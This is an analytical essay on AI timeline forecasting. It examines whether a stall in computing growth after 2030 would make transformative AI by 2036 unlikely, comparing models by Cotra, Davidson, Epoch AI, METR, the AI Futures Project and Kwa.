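# Would a slowdown in computing growth after 2030 make transformative AI by 2036 unlikely?

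## The claim and the terms it depends on

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most quantitative forecasts of its arrival start from compute, the computing power that developers use to build AI systems, which has multiplied every year for more than a decade. Chips, electricity and money all set limits to that growth, and many forecasters expect it to slow around 2030. The claim at issue here is that a stall in compute growth after 2030 is the one development that would bring every such forecast of TAI by 2036 below ten per cent. It contains four premises:

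1. The forecasting models depend on growth in compute.
2. A stall in that growth after 2030 would bring each model's probability of TAI by 2036 below ten per cent.
3. No other development would do so.
4. Such a stall has some definite likelihood.

The words "each" and "no other" make the claim demanding. It would be false if even one model stayed above ten per cent through a stall, or if any other development had the same effect as a stall. Even a model that depends on compute might stay above ten per cent, because the compute that exists by 2030, plus slower growth afterwards, might be enough to keep the chance of TAI that high. How much a possible stall should change today's forecasts also depends on how likely it is. A stall with a one-in-fifty chance of happening should hardly change them, even if it would be decisive if it happened.

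The claim also has to account for the chance that TAI arrives before 2030, which a later slowdown in compute growth cannot reduce. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), very roughly puts 40 per cent on AI with transformative effects within the next few years and 30 per cent on a slower path before 2036, with the warning that these numbers can easily move by 25 points from one day to the next. The claim is therefore plausible only as a statement about what forecasters should think if TAI has not arrived by 2030 and compute growth then stalls.

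### Where 2036 and ten per cent come from

Both numbers go back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post of 6 May 2016 by Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of TAI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also put it at 10 per cent or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1 per cent or more.

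Karnofsky based the figure mostly on long conversations about recent progress and remaining obstacles with a few technical advisers, chiefly Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He gave much less weight to expert surveys. The one he found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, implied a 10 per cent chance of AI able to carry out most human professions by 2024 on the median answer and by 2034 on the mean, but he suspected that the respondents had answered off the cuff. He did not derive the figure from compute, and he thought attempts to estimate when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain had very limited relevance to AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much attention to give the risks of advanced AI, and Karnofsky wrote that this view of the odds was important to the high priority it planned to give them.

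Coefficient Giving's later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, replaced the twenty-year period with a date, giving at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky used the same date when it was fifteen years away. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he put the chance at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

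A 10 per cent chance by 2036 is a stronger claim now than it was in 2016, because half of the twenty years have passed. Someone who held exactly 10 per cent in 2016, spread it evenly over the period and learned nothing since would now put about 5 per cent on the remaining ten years and about 3 per cent on the six years after 2030. A forecast for 2036 can therefore be below 10 per cent and still imply a higher probability per year than the minimum Karnofsky defended.

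### What the terms mean

An AI system meets Karnofsky's fuller definition of TAI if it satisfies any one of three conditions. The first is that it can do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. The second is that it can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, in 2016. The third is that it is the main driver of a transition on that scale, for instance as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon. A system would count if it read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments well enough to speed up technology as the industrial revolution did, even if it were poor at most other work.

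That makes TAI a broader category than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which 80,000 Hours defines as a system capable of doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Other forecasts are about an automated coder, an AI system that can replace the whole coding staff of an AI developer. Under the same model, an automated coder may have a high probability by 2036 and TAI a much lower one, so readers need to know which milestone a forecast covers before comparing it with the ten per cent mark.

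A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic on numbers that may have a fractional part, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That much arithmetic would take 58 days on 100,000 chips, each running at a full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

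R&D compute is the computation a developer uses for training and experiments. It excludes inference, which is running finished models for customers. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, counted as R&D compute, and about $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D compute made up about 60 per cent of the combined amount. The Anthropic figures rely on reporting by The Information.

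The compute stock is the set of AI chips in operation, worldwide or at one developer, measured by their combined speed. Epoch AI (2026) counts it in H100-equivalents, dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a fleet of chips can perform per second by the same number for one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

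Effective compute adjusts training compute for better algorithms. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

If researchers learn to reach the same performance with a third of the FLOP, the algorithmic gain is 3. 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows about 4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 12-fold. If training compute grew only 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improved as before, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold. But it is doubtful that algorithms would improve as quickly, because researchers need compute to test new ones. Some forecasters estimate a compute requirement for TAI, which is a probability distribution over the effective compute that would suffice.

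A task horizon measures an AI system's capability rather than its inputs. It is the length of the tasks the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built the best-known series from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. At a 50 per cent success rate, GPT-2 managed tasks of a few seconds and GPT-4 tasks of a few minutes. By September 2026 the leading models had passed 16 hours, the upper limit of METR's original scale, but at an 80 per cent success rate they managed only about three hours. A horizon should therefore be reported with its success rate, because the same models can look several times more or less capable depending on the rate used.

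### Halt, stall and slowdown

A slowdown is any lasting fall in the factor by which compute grows each year. A stall is a severe slowdown, in which that factor is about 1.5 or less. In a halt, total compute stops rising.

If compute grows by a factor of 4 each year from 2030 to 2036, it ends about 4,100 times larger. At a factor of 2.5 it ends about 240 times larger, and at 1.5, the fastest growth that counts as a stall, it ends 11 times larger. 80,000 Hours describes a case close to the last one, in which limits on chip manufacturing hold growth to about 50 per cent a year from 2029. It estimates that progress which used to take two years would then take three to five.

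It also matters whether chip sales or the total stock of computing power stalls. Each year's sales add to the stock, so the stock responds to a change in sales with a delay. Suppose the computing power of the chips sold each year has long grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving aside the retirement of old chips, 60 per cent of the stock is then less than a year old. If the stock is 100 units and the growth factor for sales drops to 1.5, customers buy 90 units in the next year and the stock reaches 190, a growth factor of 1.9. The stock's growth factor is 1.7 a year later and falls to about 1.55 only in the fifth year. Even if sales stayed at 60 units a year, the stock would grow by 60 per cent in the first year and 38 per cent in the second. If chip production stalled in 2031, the world's compute stock would stall only towards the middle of the decade.

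Training compute can diverge further, because a developer can take a larger share of the stock. If the world's stock grows 1.5 times in a year while one developer's share rises from 10 to 20 per cent, that developer's compute triples. This happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when the global stock tripled while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, on Epoch AI's figures. 80,000 Hours explains the longer record similarly. Each year, spending on AI chips roughly doubled and the chips became about 1.6 times more efficient at AI work, for a combined factor of 3.2. Training compute grew about fourfold a year because training runs received a rising share of the total.

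However, the growth that AI companies can get from taking a larger share of global AI compute is limited. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they had used all of it, their compute would have grown three- to fivefold, which is about one year of growth at the historical pace of training compute. Moving chips from customers to research would add less. Based on 2025 spending, Anthropic could have raised its R&D compute by a factor of about 1.7 by serving no customers, but it would have lost its revenue.

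One reallocation of this kind is already largely over. Reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for correct answers, used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so it could grow much faster than the total. 80,000 Hours reports that it now uses the majority, so it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. The METR task horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months afterwards, and 80,000 Hours attributes the change to reinforcement learning. Some of the recent rapid progress may therefore have come from a shift that developers cannot repeat.

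### Growth rates in late 2026

The summaries in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* include two estimates from October and November 2026, one of new computing capacity and one of spending at the two largest independent developers. The table lists them with Epoch AI's figures for other quantities.

| Quantity | Yearly growth factor | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, worldwide | about 2.5 | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
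| Total computing capacity of AI chips, worldwide | about 3.3 | since 2022 | Epoch AI, January 2026 data |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | about 3.3 (doubling every seven months) | since August 2024 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, in dollars | about 4 | since 2023 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, in dollars | about 3 | recent trend | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
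| Training compute of frontier language models, in FLOP | about 5 (90% interval 4 to 6) | since 2020 | Epoch AI, July 2026 |

Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed. Quarterly additions grew about 6 times a year in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a surge in orders for Nvidia's H100, and have grown 2.5 times a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2023, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales include its next generation of chips, Rubin. Total capacity has grown faster on average since 2022 than additions are growing now, because that average includes the surge. If additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will approach that rate. It is already close, since Epoch AI estimated in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times over one year.

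The spending figures are in dollars and combine training, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Because a dollar tends to buy more computation each year, the number of operations has probably grown faster than spending. It is unclear how much of the increase went to R&D, and even the physical totals are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, with research, training and inference counted together.

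Training compute has the fastest growth trend but the weakest recent evidence. The factor of 5 a year is an average since 2020. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers the most notable AI models of every kind since 2010, gives 4.1 times a year. In July 2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4, which was a year old. If the trend had continued, a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP should have followed by then. Developers may well have trained such a model without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate its compute, so the lack of a known run that size is weak evidence of a slowdown. But the average since 2020 cannot rule out a recent slowdown either.

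All of these rates are well above 1.5, the threshold for a stall, but they cannot all continue indefinitely. If the computing used in a training run grows fivefold a year while the total supply grows about two and a half times, the run's share of that supply must double every year, which can continue only until it uses the whole supply.

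## What the forecasting models assume about compute after 2030

Most of the people who forecast AI from compute already expect its growth to slow. They differ over when the slowdown starts and how much of the forecast depends on it. In its simplest form, a compute-based forecast compares the compute requirement with the effective compute available in each year:

P(TAI by year t) = P(compute requirement ≤ effective compute in year t)

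In earlier models, slower growth in compute means less is available by 2036, which makes transformative AI by then less likely. More recent models add a feedback loop in which AI automates part of the research that makes algorithms more efficient, so effective compute can keep growing quickly even if the supply of chips grows more slowly. One of the most widely cited forecasts does not include compute.

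### Forecasts from a compute requirement

These models build on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute requirement by analogy with biology, mainly from the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a human brain. She then projected how much effective compute a developer could afford.

Cotra's projection assumes that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the leading economy's GDP. That GDP grows 3 per cent a year, and the price of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years. Until spending reaches its ceiling, these trends multiply training compute by about 1.9 each year. If the leading economy is the United States, spending reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s. After that, only GDP growth and the falling price of a FLOP increase compute,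 by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

The stall in Cotra's model therefore begins after 2036. Between 2030 and 2036, the model has training compute growing about 42-fold, compared with at most 11-fold in a stall. Today's growth rates could fall by half without bringing compute growth below the pace Cotra assumed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives 2050 as the report's median date for TAI.

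Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) replaces the biological analogies with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises. Part of the error is irreducible because human text is partly unpredictable. The rest, r, measures how much evidence each token (a word or piece of a word) gives a perfect judge that a machine wrote the text. If r is in natural-logarithm units per token, the judge needs on average about ln(100)/r tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. That is about 460 tokens when r is 0.01 and about 46,000, the length of a short book, when r is 0.0001.

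The argument is that a system could do a scientist's job if a judge could not tell its work from a scientist's over the length of a scientific paper. The scaling law gives the training compute needed to reach that level. This estimate is an upper bound because it assumes that developers train the system only to imitate human text, and more efficient methods may exist. To turn the compute requirement into a date, a forecaster also needs growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms, and a maximum share of world output that anyone would spend on a training run. A stall after 2030 would change those inputs but not the requirement.

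### Models in which AI does part of the research

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept the idea of a compute requirement and added an economic model of how developers would meet it. In the Full Takeoff Model, the effective compute of the largest training run is a product of three quantities:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. By AGI he means AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He guessed that AI able to perform a fifth of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would need about a ten-thousandth as much effective compute, though he considered anything from a tenth to a hundred-millionth plausible. In his model, as AI automates more tasks, software and hardware research speeds up and GDP rises, which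 leaves more money for the next training run.

Growth slows in Davidson's model because a training run can use only a limited share of the world's chips. In a simplified version without automation, effective compute first grows about fivefold a year, then about 2.5-fold once developers can no longer increase that share. Both figures include gains in software efficiency, which Davidson thought was doubling roughly once a year. If software keeps that pace, physical compute grows only about 1.3-fold a year after the slowdown, which is slow enough to count as a stall.

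In the simplified version of Davidson's model, it takes about eight years to go from AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. Modelling human investment more carefully, with further bottlenecks, lengthens that to about twelve years, and adding AI's own contribution to research shortens it to about five. Automation can therefore compensate for slow growth in chips, but only if AI is already doing much of the research when the slowdown arrives.

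With the same compute requirement, Davidson's model gave a median of 2043 for AGI and Cotra's framework gave 2053. Part of the difference comes from Davidson's higher ceiling on spending, and part from automation. The AI Futures Project puts the model's forecast at 2040 under Davidson's own settings. It says compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that updating the model accordingly moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. With those updates, much of the probability of AGI falls before any slowdown in the 2030s could have an effect.

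Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) goes further by calculating the compute path within the model. GATE has three parts. The first turns investment in chips, factories, data centres and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into the share of work that AI can do, and the third turns automated work into economic output, part of which pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest and consume to maximise total consumption over time, discounted to the present.

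Spending in GATE is limited by how much consumption the planner is willing to give up and by adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. Physical constraints such as energy and hardware efficiency set further limits. GATE has no preset year in which growth must slow. To represent a stall after 2030, a user would have to raise the adjustment costs or tighten the physical limits, and the planner would then change investment in earlier years too.

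GATE's planner also has perfect foresight unless the user turns on an option for uncertainty, and Epoch AI expects uncertainty to reduce investment. Real companies must raise money from investors who doubt that full automation is near, so the default version may overstate how fast compute grows. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

### Extrapolating task horizons

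METR's plain extrapolation of task horizons needs no estimate of a compute requirement. It assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed interval:

horizon in the future = horizon today × 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

By September 2026, the leading models could complete tasks that take people 16 hours with 50 per cent success. Seven more doublings would bring that to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Models would get there in early 2029 at the recent doubling time of four months, or in late 2030 at the older pace of seven months. METR's method measures task length and does not estimate the probability of transformative AI.

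Taken literally, this forecast contradicts the premise that all the models depend on compute growth. As the AI Futures Project points out, the formula makes no allowance for changes in the growth of compute or of the research workforce, or for AI speeding up its own development. A stall in 2031 would not change the projection. But extending the trend is reliable only if its causes persist, so if compute growth was one of them, a forecaster who knew of a stall should no longer extend it. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

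In the online discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one commenter objected to modelling a slowdown in compute at all. The commenter argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, has historically tracked time more closely than the semiconductor industry's revenue and investment. On this view, extending the trend in a straight line would be the better guide until investment stopped or AI greatly accelerated research.

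Another participant answered by citing Nagy and colleagues (2013), who used data on 62 technologies to test whether costs fall steadily with time or with cumulative production. Production predicted costs slightly better, but the two rules performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially, which makes its effect hard to distinguish from that of time. METR's series has the same weakness. Compute grew quickly throughout the years it covers, so a trend in time and a trend in compute would both fit the data. The two trends would predict different results only if compute growth slowed.

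### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend but expresses progress in effective compute. A summary by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who discussed the model with its developers, gives the main equation for software efficiency, the model's term for algorithmic gain:

yearly gain in software efficiency = research effort × (software efficiency)^(1−β)

Research effort is research taste (skill in choosing experiments and learning from them) multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as software improves. As effective compute rises, AI automates more of the coding and later improves on human research taste, and both changes increase research effort.

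In the forecasting model, the company uses a fixed share of its chips to train AI models, another share to run experiments and another to run AI coders. Extra coders cannot fully replace missing chips, because they still need chips to test their ideas. It is very uncertain how soon a lack of chips would seriously limit research. The modellers' 90 per cent interval for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2 times to about 200 times.

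In its new model, the AI Futures Project assumes that compute growth slows over time, as it explained to a reader. This was a change from its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year until December 2027, with the world's supply growing by a factor of 2.25 a year and the company's share of it by 1.5. The new model's forecast for full coding automation is roughly five years later, and the AI Futures Project attributes about one of those years to slower growth in compute and in the human workforce.

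The steepness of the later slowdown depends on what is measured. Kwa says the model's path is close to that of his own model, in which compute grows 2 times in 2030 and growth declines very gradually afterwards. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which follows unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, has worldwide AI compute growing 2.2 times a year now and only 1.25 times by 2031. It measures compute in gigawatts of electric power, and newer chips perform more computation per gigawatt, so computing speed grows faster than these figures. The leading developer can also increase its share of the total, so the two descriptions may be compatible.

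The model's main forecast is when an automated coder will arrive. In December 2025 its median was late 2030 with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, to allow for errors in the model and possible shortages of training data, and he gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival after 2085. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median forward to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their reasons included faster progress in AI coding than they had expected. They did not cite any change in the outlook for compute.

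The AI Futures Project's next update, in August 2026, made the model less dependent on METR's trend by adding two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today and would be 20 with an automated coder, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Growing that excess from 1 to 19 would take just over four doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in the first half of 2028.

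That short calculation also leaves out compute. In the full model, compute growth affects how quickly uplift rises, but the modellers had not updated the compute inputs since December 2025. Brendan Halstead, the third author, said he had come to expect more investment in data centres than those inputs imply.

Halstead published probabilities for the dates closest to 2036. With his settings, the model gives a 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. All four figures assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow it.

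Most of that probability falls before a slowdown in the 2030s could matter. If there is no automated coder by 2030, the 60 per cent assigned to earlier dates drops out. Half of the remaining 40 per cent falls in the next five years, so Halstead's forecast, which already assumes slower compute growth, would still give about a 50 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2035. That is far above ten per cent, but it concerns coding, and the slowdown it assumes is milder than a stall.

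### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa found its forecast extremely sensitive to how METR's task horizons will grow. A change in one assumption about that growth could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note for METR, reduces the model to eight parameters and drops task horizons entirely. It has two equations:

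S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating 99 per cent of all tasks puts a hundred times as many people on each remaining one. In the second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steep the curve is.

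Kwa's model assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. That factor drops to 2 in 2030, then falls linearly to 1.25 in 2058. Even with this slowdown, the model's median date for 99 per cent automation of AI research is 2032. In most of its simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

The slowdown is mild through 2036, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that a slowdown hardly matters. The growth factor is still about 1.8 in 2036 and does not drop to the level of a stall until the late 2040s. Between the start of 2030 and the start of 2036, compute grows about 52-fold, nearly five times as much as it would at 1.5 times a year. By the median date in mid-2032, the slowdown has been under way for only two and a half years, and compute is about half of what it would have been at the earlier pace.

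Research output also depends heavily on compute in Kwa's model. He puts ζ, the exponent on compute, between about 0.5 and 0.9, so halving a developer's compute at a given moment would reduce its research output by 30 to 46 per cent. Compute grows roughly a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035 in the model, which by itself multiplies research output by between about 36 and 440. Going from no automation to 99 per cent multiplies it by only about 1.6 to 5, because α, the exponent on labour, is small. Kwa notes more generally that growth in compute affects research output more than growth in labour does.

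Kwa's model is a poor counterexample to the claim that forecasts depend on compute, because it includes only a gradual slowdown after 2030 and the claim is about a severe one. Under that gradual slowdown, AI research can still be automated in the early 2030s. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. His example of a wall is slower growth in both compute and the workforce, combined with a lack of new ideas. He also warns that he built the model in about 15 hours and that its parameters are basically educated guesses.

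### The forecasts compared

The table compares the models. The growth rates for Cotra and Kwa follow from their models' inputs, and the dates for METR's extrapolation follow from the two doubling times.

| Model | Basis of the forecast | Compute after 2030 | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Requirement from biological analogies | Grows about 1.9 times a year, then about 1.4 times from the early 2040s | TAI | Median 2050 |
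| Direct Approach (2023) | Requirement from scaling laws | Depends on the growth rates and spending ceiling the user chooses | TAI | Upper bound on the requirement |
| Davidson (2023) | Requirement, plus automation of research and the economy | Effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year once training runs cannot take a larger share of chips, before the effect of automation | AGI | Median 2043 |
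| GATE (2025) | Investment that maximises consumption over time | Follows from investment, adjustment costs and physical limits | AGI | 2034 with median settings |
| METR's extrapolation | Constant doubling time | No compute variable | Tasks of one working year, at 50 per cent success | 2029 to 2030 |
| AI Futures Model (August 2026) | Coding uplift, revenue and task horizons, plus automation of research | Growth slows gradually | Automated coder | 80 per cent by January 2035 (Halstead) |
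| Kwa (2026) | Automation of research | Grows 2 times in 2030 and about 1.8 times in 2036 | 99 per cent automation of AI research | Median 2032 |

Only some forecasting models, therefore, depend directly on growth in compute. METR's extrapolation, the short uplift calculation, and forecasts from AI revenue, such as Ege Erdil's, have no compute variable. They depend on compute only through whatever it contributed to the trends they extend.

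Compute matters a great deal in the other models, but the forecasters have already allowed for slower growth. Cotra assumes growth of only 1.9 times a year, and Kwa assumes slightly less by 2036. If growth fell from today's rates to about 2 times a year in 2030, neither would have reason to lower their forecast. They would have reason to lower it only if growth fell below the path they assumed, and a stall would be well below that path.

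The date of the slowdown matters as much as its size. Models whose median date for transformative AI is in the late 2020s or early 2030s put much of their probability before a stall could take effect. Cotra's model and the original version of Davidson's model have medians in the 2040s and 2050s, so their forecasts depend more on what happens after 2030. But they also assign less probability to transformative AI before 2036, which leaves less for a slowdown to remove.

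### From automated AI research to TAI

Five of the seven models forecast something other than TAI. This makes little difference for Davidson and GATE, because AI that can do all cognitive work would meet Karnofsky's definition if it were cheap enough to use widely. Davidson treats low cost as a separate condition. A developer may be able to train a system that can perform every task long before there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace the people doing them. His model tracks the compute for both training and running AI, but it leaves out delays between developing a system and deploying it, so its dates are probably too early for any effect on the economy.

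The gap is wider for automated coding. A company whose AI writes all its software still needs people to decide what to build and which experiments to run, and the rest of the economy may have changed little. The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts later milestones separately, including AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines this more precisely as a system that could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months of preparation and a large technology company's resources. Many jobs cannot be done remotely, so even this system might not be able to do the tasks that account for most employment or half of world wages. It would more easily qualify as TAI by doing the work of scientists.

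A stall after 2030 might do more to lengthen this second stage than to delay the automated coder. Once AI automates coding, the speed of further progress depends on whether improvements in research taste can sustain themselves without more chips. They cannot with the model's median settings, because each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 20 per cent longer than the one before. The AI Futures Project reports that the doublings become faster in 38 per cent of simulations. In some of the others, progress fades after research is automated and resumes only as the developer obtains more compute.

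Kwa noticed that when he changed a setting in the model to delay the automated coder, the time from there to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) rose from 2.7 years to more than four. During the discussion of the model, one of the modellers then tested this by delaying the automated coder to about 2040 in two different ways. Both times, superintelligence followed about four years and two months later. The modeller said the main cause was probably slower compute growth at that date, although the settings may also have affected how efficient the AI coders were.

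Kwa judges the outcome of his model in 2035 to be "clearly transformative AI", because research output would be hundreds or thousands of times higher and software at least a thousand times more efficient. That is a reasonable inference if AI research is the main obstacle to AI that can do most other work. But automation of AI research in the model approaches 100 per cent without reaching it. An AI system that still depends on people for the last fraction of that research would not meet the condition that it do all the work of human scientists unaided. It would have to qualify as transformative through its effects on the economy or on other sciences, which the model does not include.

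Halstead's August forecast implies a chance of roughly 30 per cent or more that AI will match top experts by January 2035. This milestone is closer to TAI than an automated coder, which he gives a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030. In each simulation, he set a maximum time between the two milestones, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years and no limit. Expert-level AI therefore follows within five years in at least half of the cases where the automated coder arrives by January 2030. However, Halstead added the maximum because he expects AI to speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out. If chip production failed to speed up during a stall, there would be no reason for the maximum, and the 30 per cent estimate would lose much of its support.

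## How far slower compute growth delays capability

Compute raises AI capability by letting developers train larger models and run the experiments through which they find better algorithms. When compute growth slows, the growth of training runs slows almost immediately, while the effect on algorithms builds up over years. The length of the delay depends mostly on how heavily algorithmic progress relies on compute growth, and researchers disagree widely about that.

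### The proportional rule

One answer is that capability growth falls in the same proportion as compute growth. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive this rule in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* from two equations. In the first, METR's 50 per cent task horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the algorithmic gain A:

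Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Doubling the size of a training run has the same effect on the horizon as doubling the efficiency of the algorithm.

The second equation describes where better algorithms come from. It adapts a standard model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a developer spends on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find. The equation has no term for research labour, whether human or AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that compute limits progress more than research labour does, and they acknowledge that others may dispute this.

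Suppose that E grows at a steady rate. If algorithms improve very quickly, the next improvements become harder faster than the extra experiments can make up for, and progress slows. If algorithms improve slowly, the growing number of experiments speeds progress up. The growth of A therefore settles at a steady rate:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so compute that quadruples each year has twice the growth rate of compute that doubles each year.

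If training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total. The two equations then combine into one:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. In principle γ could change as models grow. But the horizon and R&D compute both grew exponentially, at roughly constant rates, up to 2025, and in this model that can happen only if γ is constant. Horizon growth is then a fixed multiple of compute growth. For OpenAI between 2018 and 2025, the multiple was close to one.

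A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3 times a year. If a stall cut growth in R&D compute from 3.3 times a year to 1.5 times, the exponential growth rate would fall by about two-thirds. Under the proportional rule, the horizon would then double about every 20 months instead of every seven. In a halt, the horizon would eventually stop growing.

Adding human researchers to the second equation changes the result only slightly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same arithmetic, stopping compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 90 per cent if hiring continued. Hiring might well slow too, since the same investment pays for researchers and compute.

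### A test on Llama and Qwen models

The rule assumes that γ is constant, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same algorithms for every size of model in its family, so differences in horizon within a family should come from training compute alone. If γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales gives a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

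They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels (a partial R² of 0.906).

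The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with too little for their size. To correct for this, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same prediction error. The fit improved to an R² of 0.949, with a slope of about 0.45. At that slope, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

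This is reasonable evidence for the first equation, since the points cover about four orders of magnitude in compute. But it comes from only two families of models, and a curve that bends downwards (R² = 0.972) fits slightly better than a straight line. The test also keeps algorithms fixed, so it cannot show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. The assumption that it does lengthens the delays as much as γ does, and is the one critics dispute.

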